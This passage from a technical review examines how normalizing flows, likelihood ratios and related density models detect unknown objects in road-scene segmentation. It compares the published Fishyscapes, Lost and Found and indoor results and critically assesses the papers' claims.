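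Blum and colleagues used the public Cityscapes version of DeepLabv3+ without changing its weights, so its overlap score stayed at 80.3%. Retraining the network for dropout sampling lowered that score to 73.8%. They exported the feature vectors of all the training images, about 22 million for a layer with stride 16. The layer they chose is in the decoder, the part of the network that restores resolution, so it probably yields more vectors. They set aside 2,000 vectors for validation and testing and trained the flow on the rest for 200,000 iterations.

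The flow needs no class labels, whereas the Gaussians of the previous section need one for every training vector. The flow fits a single density to road, sky, cars and everything else. Blum and colleagues cite not needing labels as an advantage, because a location on a coarse map often covers several classes and has no single correct label. The drawback is that one model has to represent all the clusters.

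They found it critical to take the features before the ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. Some channels may be negative for every training vector, and after the ReLU such a channel is always zero. A density model can then raise the training likelihood without limit by narrowing its distribution for that channel. Each tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 to the log-density of every vector but provides no useful information about roads. In practice, training on features taken after the ReLU became highly unstable.

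The number of steps and the learning rate can be tuned without anomalies by comparing the NLL on held-out normal vectors. But a better fit to normal features doesn't necessarily improve detection, since a flow can also give unknown objects a high density. Blum and colleagues used validation images with anomalies to choose the feature layer and the strength of an input perturbation, so the complete detector depends on anomaly data even though the flow's weights aren't trained on it.

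*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) also trains a small flow on the features of an already trained model, but does so without anomalies, partly to avoid researchers' bias in selecting them.

### Choosing a layer

Blum and colleagues compared layers by their AP on the Lost and Found validation images. They did the same for a nearest-neighbour density, which scores a new vector by its similarity to the closest stored vectors. They tested four layers with both methods:

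| DeepLabv3+ layer | Nearest-neighbour AP | Flow AP |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the encoder (unit 8) | 1.00% | 2.41% |
| Module that pools context at several scales | 2.97% | training failed |
| First decoder layer tested | 3.84% | 0.16% |
| Second decoder layer tested | 2.46% | 2.77% |

Each method used the layer where it performed best, which was the first decoder layer for the nearest-neighbour method and the second for the flow. The flow performed worst on the first decoder layer, where its training didn't converge. Blum and colleagues suspect that the distribution at the pooling module was so sharply peaked that the computation became numerically unstable.

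In 2019, Blum and colleagues suggested that this contrast arises because deep layers map normal images to simple distributions with one peak, which nearest neighbours approximate easily. In the 2021 journal version, they instead cited the high dimension of these layers and the possibility that the flow is poorly suited to their distributions. The later explanation seems more plausible, because a flow should also fit a simple distribution with one peak easily.

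The choice also rested on a small difference, 2.77% for the selected layer against 2.52% for the best encoder layer, on only 100 validation images with very small objects. A different layer might well have scored best on another set of images.

### Perturbing the input

Before scoring, Blum and colleagues alter the test image slightly, a step they adopted from ODIN and the image-level Mahalanobis method. They compute the image's average NLL and pass its gradient back through the flow and the segmenter to the pixels. In the usual version, each pixel's value then shifts by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the image look more normal. Normal content is expected to respond more strongly than anomalous content, which widens the gap between their scores.

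On the Static validation images, adding the perturbation with a magnitude of 0.25 raised AP from 36.0% to 39.2%, and this magnitude was used from then on. Any magnitude from 0.2 to 0.5 gave nearly the same result, but almost all of the gain disappeared at 1.0. On the Static test set, the perturbation raised AP from 52.5% to 55.4%.

These gains require a backward pass through the whole network for every image. Blum and colleagues couldn't apply the same step to the softmax confidence baseline because their graphics card ran out of memory.

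### Putting several layers on one scale

Different layers pick up different things, so it makes sense to fit a flow to each of several layers and combine the scores. The raw NLLs are not comparable, however, because they depend on the length and spread of each layer's vectors. Blum and colleagues subtract the average NLL of the training vectors, which estimates the entropy of the fitted distribution:

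N̄(z) = N(z) − average of N over the training vectors

An average normal vector then scores zero in every layer. For a Gaussian, the result follows in a few lines. The NLL is

N(z) = ½ D²(z) + ½ log det S + (d/2) log 2π

Only D² varies from vector to vector. Its average over the vectors used to fit μ and S is the trace of S⁻¹S, the d × d identity matrix, and that trace is d. The average NLL is therefore ½ d plus the same two constants, and subtracting it leaves

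N̄(z) = ½ (D²(z) − d)

Blum and colleagues write that the normalized score "corresponds to" the Mahalanobis distance in this case. The two rank pixels within a layer identically, but the score is half the squared distance, shifted so that its average is zero. With 256 features, a squared distance of 256 gives a score of 0, and a squared distance of 300 gives a score of 22.

Subtracting the average gives every layer's scores the same centre but not the same spread. If the vectors are Gaussian, the normalized score has a standard deviation of √(d/2), which is 11 for 256 features and 23 for 1,024. A score of 30 would be fairly unusual in the smaller layer but unremarkable in the larger one. Marchal and colleagues, who adopted the same normalization, also divide by a standard deviation estimated on a small validation set.

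Blum and colleagues tested two ways of combining the layers:

- The minimum takes the lowest normalized score at each pixel, so a pixel counts as anomalous only if every layer finds it improbable. This suppresses false alarms on normal content that happens to be rare in one layer's training vectors.
- Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the scores. The weights come from the Lost and Found validation images, so this variant learns directly from labelled anomalies.

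Suppose three layers give a pixel scores of 40, 35 and 2. The minimum is 2, an ordinary value, while the equally weighted average is about 26. The minimum is the better score if the pixel shows an unusual wall, but it would miss a crate whose features in one layer resemble those of asphalt.

### The Fishyscapes results

Two of the four test sets in the 2019 results are versions of Fishyscapes Web. A script builds them by collecting recent object images from the internet and pasting them into Cityscapes scenes. Each table cell gives AP, then FPR95, both in percent.

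| Score | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 / 95.0 | 2.6 / 95.0 | 2.8 / 95.0 | 0.3 / 95.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4 / 39.8 | 23.6 / 33.4 | 23.8 / 37.8 | 2.9 / 44.8 |
| Extra class for void | 45.0 / 19.4 | 52.9 / 13.3 | 56.8 / 14.7 | 10.3 / 22.1 |
| Dropout sampling | 48.7 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 15.9 | 54.7 / 15.3 | 9.8 / 38.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 44.0 / 20.2 | 50.4 / 13.7 | 36.5 / 33.1 | 3.5 / 30.0 |
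| Flow, one layer | 40.9 / 21.3 | 61.2 / 10.8 | 30.4 / 34.6 | 3.0 / 32.9 |
| Flow, logistic regression | 57.2 / 13.4 | 73.2 / 6.0 | 40.4 / 26.5 | 4.7 / 24.4 |
| Flow, minimum | 62.1 / 17.4 | 78.9 / 9.3 | 41.9 / 47.1 | 4.3 / 47.2 |

On Lost and Found, the flow variants reach an AP of 3.0% to 4.7%, compared with 40.9% to 62.1% on Static. Much of this gap arises because Lost and Found has a smaller share of anomalous pixels. On Static, where 2.5% of pixels are anomalous, the logistic regression has an FPR95 of 13.4%, so its precision at 95% recall is about 15%. If only 0.3% of pixels were anomalous, the same error rates would give a precision of 2.1%. The higher FPR95 on Lost and Found lowers this further, to 1.2%.

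Blum and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the scenes, which contain very small objects and surroundings that look quite different from those in Cityscapes. They conclude that embedding methods (those that score feature vectors) are sensitive to visual appearance. They still consider the flow promising for safety-critical use because its false positive rate is fairly low at high recall. The rate is low for the logistic regression but not for the minimum, whose FPR95 of 47.2% on Lost and Found is worse than that of softmax entropy.

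The minimum has a worse FPR95 than the logistic regression on all four sets, even though it has a higher AP on three of them. This fits how the minimum works. Its most confident detections include few false positives, which helps AP, but it gives an object a low score if even one layer fails to respond to it. The detector then needs a much lower threshold to recover the last few anomalous pixels.

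The flow also didn't clearly outperform Gaussians, despite being more flexible. On Lost and Found, the single-layer flow has about the same AP as the Gaussian mixture of Postels and colleagues and a worse FPR95 (32.9% against 24%), assuming both studies used the same test images. The studies used different layers and settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but there is no sign of a large gain from the more complex density.

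In *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) report one row for embedding density from the November 2020 benchmark, with 4.65% AP and 24.36% FPR95 on Lost and Found and 62.14% AP and 17.43% FPR95 on Static. These match the 2019 values after rounding, but the Lost and Found results come from the logistic regression and the Static results from the minimum. The row therefore shows the variant with the higher AP on each test set, and no single detector achieved both results.

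The perturbation experiment gives a Static test AP of 55.4% at the magnitude used in all experiments, but the main results give 40.9% for the single-layer flow. The journal version repeats the 55.4% figure, and neither version explains the difference. The perturbation experiment may have used another layer or a combination of layers.

### The fall between March and June 2019

Between the March and June versions of Fishyscapes Web, the single-layer flow's AP fell from 61.2% to 30.4%, and the minimum's fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The nearest-neighbour density's AP fell less. Softmax entropy, dropout sampling and the extra void class stayed level or improved slightly, so harder objects can't be the main reason for these drops.

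Blum and colleagues changed how they pasted the objects for June. They matched the objects' colours more closely to the Cityscapes scene and added motion blur, distance-dependent blur, and glow effects. They concluded in the journal version that the embedding methods had been picking up blending artifacts in March. Part of the high density score had come from traces of image editing, such as an edge too sharp for its surroundings.

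In January 2020 Blum and colleagues added another check. They pasted ordinary Cityscapes objects, such as cars and people, into some of the images and counted them as normal. A detector that mainly responded to pasting would have flagged these too. The check showed no such effect for the embedding methods, so they considered the problem fixed from June onwards. The benchmark row that Di Biase and colleagues report for the October 2020 version has an AP of 29.16% and an FPR95 of 38.80%, much closer to the June results than to the March ones.

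The same doubt applies to Static, since Blum and colleagues describe a simpler pasting procedure for it than the one they used for the June web images. They applied later improvements to the Static validation images but don't mention doing so for the test set. The June web results are probably the better measure of how well this flow detects pasted objects. Lost and Found is the only one of these sets with real objects instead of pasted ones.

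### Do flows beat nearest neighbours?

Blum and colleagues wrote in 2019 that flow-based density outperforms nearest-neighbour methods on all datasets, and took this as a sign that a flow captures the true distribution better. Their results support this only for the combinations of layers. The single-layer flow has a lower AP than the nearest-neighbour density on Lost and Found, Static and the June web set, and a higher one only on the March web set, where the pasting artifacts inflated the scores. (If 55.4% were the correct single-layer AP on Static, the flow would be ahead on two of the four sets.) The pattern for the single layer is the same in FPR95, where only the logistic regression beats the nearest-neighbour density on all four sets. The journal version omits the claim.

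Comparing the combined flows with the nearest-neighbour method doesn't isolate the effect of the density model. The nearest-neighbour method finds the 20 stored vectors closest to a new one and sums a similarity term for each, based on the angle between the vectors, not their lengths. A single layer requires more than 10,000 searches per image, so Blum and colleagues used one layer and stored vectors from only 1,000 of the 2,975 training images. The combined flows used several layers and all of the images, and the logistic regression also used labelled anomalies. Any of these differences could explain the better results.

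The single-layer comparison is fairer, but the flow still had more training images and the input perturbation. In the validation results, the flow did better in two layers and nearest neighbours did better in the other two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a flow is the more accurate density model for road features.

The stronger argument for the flow is practical. A nearest-neighbour method has to store vectors and search them for every location, while a flow summarizes them in its weights. In the journal version, Blum and colleagues report that the single-layer flow takes about as long as methods that need only one pass through the segmenter. Other methods with extra processing took up to a hundred times longer.

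### The same idea indoors

Marchal and colleagues used the method to separate furniture, people and other objects from the structure of a room. They trained a 32-step Real NVP only on features of floors, walls, ceilings and windows, so any object should score as improbable. They discarded features whose surroundings contained both structure and objects, so that the flow would not learn to score these mixtures as probable.

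Their comparison with nearest neighbours is fairer because both methods combine the same four layers by logistic regression. On photographs from the same collection as the training data, the result depended on the network that supplied the features:

| Data used to train the feature network | Nearest-neighbour AP | Flow AP |
|---|---|---|
| NYU, the indoor photographs used for the flow | 76.7% | 88.9% |
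| ImageNet, general photographs | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| ADE20K, labelled scenes | 73.9% | 65.7% |

The order was the same on a second, more varied test set of 45 images. Marchal and colleagues also report that flow training was unstable with the ImageNet and ADE20K features, so they had to stop it early. They attribute the instability to the lack of batch normalization in those networks, which leaves the features more spread out. So a flow can clearly beat nearest neighbours when its training goes well, but it is more sensitive to the features it receives.

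The reductions in time and memory were more consistent. The flow took 30 to 100 milliseconds per image, depending on the layer, while the nearest-neighbour method took 250 to 1,950 milliseconds. The flow used 130 to 230 megabytes of memory, and the nearest-neighbour method used 1,360 to 11,000. Marchal and colleagues also report that a flow with 16 steps segments nearly as well as one with 32 and runs considerably faster.

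## Why can a flow rate an unknown object as likely, and what corrects it?

Maximum-likelihood training raises a flow's density on normal feature vectors. It uses no examples of unknown objects, so the objective doesn't directly require their density to be low. Total probability must equal one, which limits how much is left for other feature vectors but doesn't determine which of them receive it. Flows trained on images often assign high density to images unlike their training data.

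### The failure on images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. They analysed a version of Glow, a flow for images, that changes volume by the same factor for every image. In this version the effect persists whatever the parameter values, and for any latent density whose logarithm is concave, such as a normal distribution. They concluded that likelihood alone can't identify inputs that resemble the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report the same failure for Real NVP, a flow that they trained on ImageNet photographs and that gave higher likelihoods to celebrity portraits and house numbers.

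A vector can have high density and still be atypical. Samples from a 256-dimensional standard normal distribution have a mean NLL of about 363, with a standard deviation of 11. The origin has the lowest possible NLL, 235, but samples practically never land near it.

A typicality test therefore flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. It still fails when the likelihoods of unknown inputs overlap with those of the data the model was trained to represent. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes this failure in a Glow model trained on celebrity portraits. The model's log-likelihoods for CIFAR images peak at nearly the same value as those for the portraits. The likelihoods overlap less in two other kinds of generative model on the same data, so the failure depends on the model as well as the images.

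Kirichenko and colleagues trace the problem to the coupling layers, which use half of the values to scale and shift the other half. A large scale raises the log-determinant, but it also pushes the outputs away from zero unless the shift cancels most of the input. The layer therefore gives a high likelihood when it can predict one half from the other. If the prediction error shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the best scale grows tenfold, which adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood per value. In a 64 × 64 colour image, one layer changes 6,144 values, so the gain can reach about 14,000.

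In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours whatever the subject. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on pictures of clothing. It also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, and its scales were especially large in plain backgrounds. A flow can therefore rate a smooth image as more likely than the varied photographs it was trained on.

They also found that layers pass information to one another. In one experiment, the layers alternated between predicting the top and bottom halves of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits absent from the training data. The first layer had encoded the top half into the bottom half, and the second used that information to reconstruct the top. Narrowing the network inside each coupling layer improved detection.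 Poor detection isn't caused by a lack of capacity, because flows could separate two datasets when explicitly trained to do so.

### Do features avoid the problem?

A flow over single feature vectors doesn't receive neighbouring pixels, so it can't directly exploit their similar colours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that detection improves when a flow learns from high-level features instead of images. But the channels of a feature vector are also correlated, and if some of these correlations hold for both known and unknown objects, a flow could exploit them in the same way.

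von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021), in *DAAIN*, found a clear failure on the internal activations of a segmentation network. They took ESPNet, a segmenter trained on Cityscapes, enlarged its activations to the image size and sampled them at a fixed set of random, well-spaced positions. This gave one vector of 1,784 numbers per image. They trained a flow on vectors from normal images and tested it on the same kind of images with fog, frost, an upside-down flip or adversarial perturbations (small changes computed to mislead the segmenter). The flow did not give the altered images lower likelihoods.

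The latent vectors still carried useful information. Von Baußnern and colleagues tried several scores on them and report the best configuration for each. A score based on how rare each latent value was in training had an average AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.673 for the vector's squared length. The squared length is the latent part of the NLL up to constants, so this part of the density was also somewhat useful in a suitable configuration. Fog and flipped images each reached an AUROC of 1.000 in their best configuration, while three of the four adversarial attacks stayed below 0.6.

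These results are only indirect evidence about unknown objects, because the alterations affect the whole image and the vector mixes activations from many places and layers. A flow that scores each location separately has a different task. Still, a density fitted to a segmenter's activations can clearly be unreliable.

### Two causes with the same symptom

Suppose a crate on the road gets a low NLL. One possible cause is feature collapse, where the encoder, the network that computes the features, maps the crate onto road features. Postels and colleagues considered this cause for their Gaussian scores. The other possible cause is that the flow assigns high density to the crate's vector even though the vector lies away from all known features.

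The second error is hard to avoid because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, any flow short of the perfect optimum puts some probability outside the training data. Moving that probability to another empty region leaves the training likelihood unchanged, so the architecture and the course of training determine where it ends up. The shape of the latent distribution also matters. A standard normal is one connected cloud, which a smooth invertible map can stretch but can't cut. If the known features form separate clusters, thin bridges of density remain between them, and an unknown object's features may fall on one.

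The NLL of the missed crate is not enough to identify the cause. The crate's distance to the nearest stored training vectors would help, because a crate that the encoder has mapped onto road features should have very close neighbours. Researchers can also change one component and keep the other fixed.

A flow's performance can depend heavily on the encoder that supplies its features. Delić and colleagues trained the same kind of flow on features from two versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. Mean AP over three validation sets was 51.9% with the version trained on ImageNet labels and 68.7% with the version trained without labels through DINOv3, a self-supervised method.

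However, better features don't always help. In *FlowCLAS*, Lee, Leveugle and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind the Mahalanobis score, tested an existing flow method, FastFlow, on rendered scenes of a robot arm in lunar orbit. Replacing its standard features with stronger ones from a large transformer lowered AP from 29.2% to 13.5%. They suggest that the distribution of the richer features is too complex for the flow, which would make this a failure of the density model. Neither experiment completely separates the causes, because new features also change how hard the density is to fit.

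### A separate density for each class

Delić and colleagues address the density model by making the flow in SAFe conditional on the class. For each class y, the flow maps a feature vector z to its own latent vector η_y, and the density is

log p(z|y) = log N(η_y; μ_y, σ_y²) + log |det J_y|

The class affects this calculation in three places:

- Every class has an embedding, a learned list of numbers, which the coupling network receives along with its usual input.
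- The embedding also scales and shifts the activations inside the coupling network.
- The latent distribution is a separate Gaussian for each class, with a learned mean μ_y and a learned variance σ_y² for each channel.

In training, the class y comes from the Cityscapes labels, and Delić and colleagues use only locations where one class covers more than 90% of the image patch. A new image has no labels, so they compute the marginal density over all classes, as Mukhoti and colleagues did with Gaussians. A vector counts as anomalous only if it is improbable under every class with appreciable weight.

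Giving each class its own density removes the need for bridges of probability density between classes. In the earlier example of two clusters around −5 and +5, a single Gaussian had its peak in the empty middle. An unconditional flow can do much better, but it still has to connect the two clusters. If each cluster is instead a class with its own Gaussian, and the classes are equally common, the NLL is 13.4 at 0 and 1.6 at +5.

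In their ablation, which removes or changes one component at a time, Delić and colleagues trained a single flow on one ConvNeXt feature map. Mean AP was 58.0% for the unconditional version and 68.7% for the full conditional version. FPR95 fell only from 8.8% to 7.8%, so conditioning mostly reduced false positives among the highest-scoring pixels.

The three routes are largely redundant. Removing any one of them leaves AP between 67.4% and 68.1%, which suggests that the flow needs class information but can receive it in several ways. Learned embeddings matter more than any single route, since AP falls to 64.9% when they are replaced with fixed codes that treat all classes as equally different. Delić and colleagues also tried fixed latent Gaussians with unit variance, which lowered AP by less than one point.

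Conditioning requires a class label for every training vector, whereas the flow of Blum and colleagues didn't need class labels. It also multiplies the number of density evaluations at each location by the number of classes. SAFe's three flows have 258 million trainable parameters in total. Conditioning also can't correct feature collapse.

### Contrastive training with pasted objects

By contrast, Lee and colleagues show the flow anomalies during training in *FlowCLAS*. They cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, resize them at random and paste them into Cityscapes images. A frozen transformer computes the features of the combined image. The flow's two main training objectives are a likelihood objective that uses only the normal locations and a contrastive objective that separates normal latent vectors from those of the pasted objects.

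For the contrastive objective, a small extra layer projects each latent vector to 128 numbers and scales it to length one. The similarity of two projected vectors is then their dot product. Training draws an anchor vector a, a positive example a⁺ from the same group (normal or anomalous) and a set of negative examples a⁻ from the other group. The loss for this pair is

L = −log [ exp(a·a⁺/τ) / (exp(a·a⁺/τ) + Σ exp(a·a⁻/τ)) ]

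The constant τ is 0.13. The loss is 0.045 when the similarity is 0.9 to the positive example and 0.5 to a single negative one, and it rises to 0.69 when the two similarities are equal. Reducing the loss therefore moves the two groups apart. A third objective trains a small classifier on the latent vectors to assign the usual Cityscapes classes.

The final anomaly score leaves out the Jacobian term:

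score = 1 − exp( (1/C) log p(η) )

Here C is the number of channels. The score rises as η moves away from the mean of the latent Gaussian, but it does not account for how much the flow stretched the space. It is therefore no longer the density of the original feature vector, although Lee and colleagues still describe it as a likelihood-based score.

On the Lost and Found validation images, FlowCLAS reaches an AP of 88.8% and an FPR95 of 0.7%. FastFlow, with the same features, has an AP of 8.9% and an FPR95 of 94.4%, about as bad as random scores. A smoothing step that uses object masks accounts for part of this gap, but FlowCLAS still reaches an AP of 86.1% without it.

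The ablation shows more clearly what the contrastive loss contributes. It uses a smaller transformer and no smoothing. Each cell lists AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Training of the flow | Pasted objects | Lost and Found | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | no | 62.6 / 7.2 | 57.8 / 23.7 |
| With classification into 19 classes | no | 13.0 / 66.3 | 48.1 / 59.8 |
| With classification as normal or anomalous | yes | 75.4 / 2.4 | 83.9 / 8.2 |
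| With 19 classes and one for anomalies | yes | 75.8 / 3.9 | 86.0 / 7.0 |
| With low likelihood for anomalies | yes | 77.9 / 2.9 | 87.5 / 9.9 |
| With contrastive loss | yes | 79.6 / 1.6 | 88.4 / 5.5 |
| With contrastive loss and 19 classes | yes | 80.7 / 1.4 | 90.6 / 5.0 |

The likelihood-only flow reaches 62.6% on Lost and Found, even with weaker features than FastFlow's. Most of the gap between FastFlow and FlowCLAS must therefore come from other differences in architecture or training, and FastFlow's 8.9% is a poor estimate of what a flow can do without anomalies.

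Most of the remaining gain comes from pasted objects. Lowering their likelihood raises AP on Lost and Found by 15.3 points over likelihood-only training, and the contrastive loss adds another 1.7. The contrastive loss improves FPR95 more noticeably, reducing it from 2.9% to 1.6% on Lost and Found and from 9.9% to 5.5% on Road Anomaly. The classification objective is very harmful unless it is used with pasted objects, where it helps.

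Lee and colleagues also added the contrastive training to two existing flows, FastFlow and UFlow. FastFlow's AP rose from 29.1% to 40.8%, but its FPR95 worsened from 41.7% to 84.9%. UFlow improved on both measures, with AP rising from 20.7% to 48.7% and FPR95 falling from 66.7% to 49.3%.

How well contrastive training works also depends on the encoder. On Lost and Found, FlowCLAS had an AP of 15.0% with features from a transformer trained only on ImageNet, and 81.0% with features from a nearly identical transformer trained on a much larger dataset.

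### Dividing by a second density

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the same feature vector. One density, p_in, describes normal features, and another, p_out, describes proxy anomalies such as pasted objects. The score is

log LR(z) = log p_out(z) − log p_in(z)

A vector counts as anomalous if the second density explains it better than the first. The absolute value of either density doesn't matter, and anything that both densities share cancels. To see why, split the information in z into a shared part a, such as brightness or blur, and a distinguishing part b. If the shared part has the same distribution in both groups, then

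p_in(z) = p(a) · p_in(b|a)

p_out(z) = p(a) · p_out(b|a)

The factor p(a) cancels in the ratio, leaving p_out(b|a) / p_in(b|a). For example, suppose an ordinary but blurred wall has an NLL of 350 under the normal density and 365 under the proxy density, while a crate has NLLs of 330 and 310. The normal density alone ranks the wall as more anomalous, because 350 is higher than 330. The log ratio is −15 for the wall and +20 for the crate, so it correctly ranks the crate as more anomalous.

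The ratio also removes the effect of stretching the feature space. If one invertible map sends z to η, both densities contain the same factor |det J|, which cancels:

p_out(z) / p_in(z) = p_out(η) / p_in(η)

Such a map can change how a single density ranks two vectors, but not how a likelihood ratio ranks them. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) also cites the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which shows that for two known distributions, no test detects more anomalies than the likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate. This guarantee applies only to anomalies that follow p_out, so it covers the proxies but not necessarily real road obstacles.

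Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, add a small module to a segmenter and leave the segmenter itself unchanged. The module takes features from a frozen transformer and estimates p_out and p_in, either as Gaussian mixtures or with a linear classifier. The complete score also includes the segmenter's highest class score:

log p_out(z) − log p_in(z) − max_c s_c

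Subtracting the class score lowers a pixel's anomaly score if the segmenter gives some known class a high score. Nayal and colleagues train the module directly on this combined score, using pasted objects as anomalies.

The third term, s_c, weakens the cancellation argument. In the Gaussian version, it is a log density, so it can add the shared content back into the score. Nayal and colleagues justify the sum by treating the module and the segmenter as independent sources of evidence, but both use features from the same transformer.

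The linear version starts with the logarithm of the softmax probability and drops the normalizing term because it doesn't affect which class is highest. But the term varies from pixel to pixel, so dropping it changes how the pixels rank. For example, two pixels with scores of (10, 0) and (3, −7) have the same softmax probabilities but different highest scores. Keeping that difference may well help, but the result is no longer a ratio of two densities.

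#### A ratio without densities

Hölle and colleagues estimate the ratio without fitting either density. If a classifier learns from equal numbers of normal and proxy vectors, Bayes' rule gives

p_out(z) / p_in(z) = P(anomalous|z) / P(normal|z)

An output of 0.9 for "anomalous" therefore corresponds to a ratio of 9. Unequal numbers of training examples in the two classes multiply every ratio by the same constant, which changes only the threshold. The classifier doesn't have to fit a density to 1,024 features, which is difficult, and three small layers are enough.

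An ordinary classifier often becomes very confident far away from its training data. Hölle and colleagues therefore train it to output two non-negative amounts of evidence, e_out for anomalous and e_in for normal, and use the ratio

(e_out + 1) / (e_in + 1)

The training loss penalizes evidence for the wrong answer. With evidence of 99 and 0, the ratio is 100. The ratio is 1 both when there is no evidence and when there is evidence of 49 on each side, so the score doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar vector from a familiar but ambiguous one.

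Their toy example illustrates this caution. Normal values have a mean of −0.4 and anomalous values a mean of 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true log ratio is 0.8x, so at x = 6 the correct probability of "anomalous" is 99.2%. That confidence is justified if the two distributions are exactly right. It is a problem on roads because real anomalies may not resemble the proxies, and unfamiliar normal objects may not resemble the training images.

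Across five test sets, the cautious classifier averaged 90.9% AP and 2.5% FPR95, compared with 87.4% and 4.4% for an ordinary one. The improvement was largest on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where AP rose from 73.7% to 80.9% and FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. Hölle and colleagues point out that the boxes and pallets in that set differ considerably from the COCO objects used in training.

A ratio can miss an obstacle that the normal density alone would flag. Suppose the obstacle resembles neither normal roads nor the proxies, and its NLL is 500 under p_in and 510 under p_out. The NLL under p_in is high enough to flag it, but the log ratio of −10 marks it as normal. Density estimates are unreliable this far from the training data, so the log ratio could just as easily have been positive.

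### A flow on the segmenter's energy

Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata (2023), in *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow*, greatly reduce what the flow has to model. Their method, FlowEneDet, gives the flow two numbers per pixel instead of a long feature vector. Both come from the free energy of the segmenter's class scores:

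E = −log (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₉))

A low energy means that at least one class score is high. Unlike the softmax, the energy retains the overall level of the scores. The crate pixel from the first section has a score of 6 for road and 0 for every other class, which gives a −E of 6.04. A pixel with a score of 12 for road and 6 for every other class has the same softmax probabilities but a −E of 12.04. If the trained classifier is read as a model of its inputs, exp(−E) is proportional to the density of the input, so the second pixel is more familiar.

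The first input to the flow is −E, which stands for correctly classified pixels. The second stands for wrongly classified and unknown ones:

log(1 − exp(−E))

As printed, this formula has no real value when −E is positive, as it is for both pixels in the example. A working implementation therefore has to rescale the energy or use a different form. The second input is a function of the first, so it adds no information.

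The flow gets its additional information from the neighbourhood of 7 × 7 locations that its coupling networks take in and from labelled negatives used in training. Gudovskiy and colleagues count a pixel as negative if the segmenter misclassifies it or if Cityscapes marks it as void. The flow computes a likelihood for each of the two categories, and training maximizes the probability of the correct one. The anomaly score is the output for the negative category. A second version also passes the flow 32 numbers that summarize the segmenter's features at each location.

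These are the results on the Fishyscapes validation images, again as AP and then FPR95 in percent.

| Score | Segmenter | Lost and Found | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | DeepLabv3+ | 25.8 / 32.3 | 31.7 / 37.3 |
| Flow on energy | DeepLabv3+ | 37.1 / 11.4 | 46.3 / 20.2 |
| Flow on energy and features | DeepLabv3+ | 28.7 / 18.5 | 25.3 / 32.7 |
| Flow on energy | SegFormer-B2 | 39.9 / 18.7 | 55.9 / 17.2 |
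| Flow on energy and features | SegFormer-B2 | 42.2 / 11.1 | 47.6 / 37.5 |

The energy-only flow clearly improves on the plain energy score with DeepLabv3+, although the two rows use slightly different trained versions of the segmenter. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the flow, since the neighbourhood and the negative labels could also help an ordinary classifier.

Adding features helps only with SegFormer on Lost and Found, where it lowers FPR95 considerably. On Static it worsens results with both segmenters. Gudovskiy and colleagues suspect that their simple averaging of the features loses information about the pasted objects. For SegFormer with features on Lost and Found, averaging the scores over three image sizes then raises AP to 56.1% and cuts FPR95 to 3.9%. With smaller 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, AP is 52.0%.

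FlowEneDet adds little computation and leaves the segmenter unchanged, but it can miss unknown objects that the segmenter scores like a known class. If a crate gets the same high road score as asphalt, the energy-only flow can detect it only from its surroundings. The negative category also includes mistakes on known classes, so a misclassified bus can get a high anomaly score. Flagging that mistake may be useful in driving, but it counts as a false alarm on an anomaly benchmark.

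### The price of proxy anomalies

FlowCLAS and both ratio methods need proxy anomalies. SAFe needs none, and FlowEneDet takes its negatives from errors and void regions in Cityscapes. These choices affect how well a detector handles unanticipated objects.

COCO contains many animals, including cows, horses and elephants, and so do the AnomalyTrack and Road Anomaly test sets. Hölle and colleagues' ordinary ratio classifier has an AP of more than 91% on both sets, but only 73.7% on the boxes and pallets of LostAndFound-NoKnown. Object size also differs between these sets, so the unfamiliar objects probably explain only part of the drop. PixOOD, which uses no proxies, has a higher AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown than either full ratio method (85.1%, against 81.0% for Nayal and colleagues and 80.9% for Hölle and colleagues), but its FPR95 is worse (4.5%, against 1.5% and 1.2%).

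Proxies also mustn't contain known classes, or the detector learns to flag ordinary cars and people. They have to suit the setting too. For their lunar-orbit scenes, Lee and colleagues removed the backgrounds from COCO photographs because colourful surroundings would have contrasted too strongly with black space.

Even SAFe makes some use of anomalous images. Delić and colleagues put the outputs of its three flows on a common scale using statistics from a validation set that includes anomalous pixels. The flows aren't trained on these pixels, and the scaling uses a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

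## What changes when the density model is trained together with the segmenter?

Most of the Gaussians and flows described so far learn from a network that has finished training, so they can't change its features. The same is true of FlowCLAS and SAFe, which use frozen encoders. A density model can also take part in training the segmenter. In GMMSeg, the features adapt to Gaussian mixtures, which then score new images. In NFlowJS, a flow generates artificial anomalies for the segmenter to learn from, but the finished detector doesn't use the flow.

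### Lower loss from smaller features

With a frozen encoder, the feature vectors are fixed, so the average NLL falls only if the density model fits them better. If the encoder is also trained on the NLL, it can lower the NLL by changing the feature vectors.

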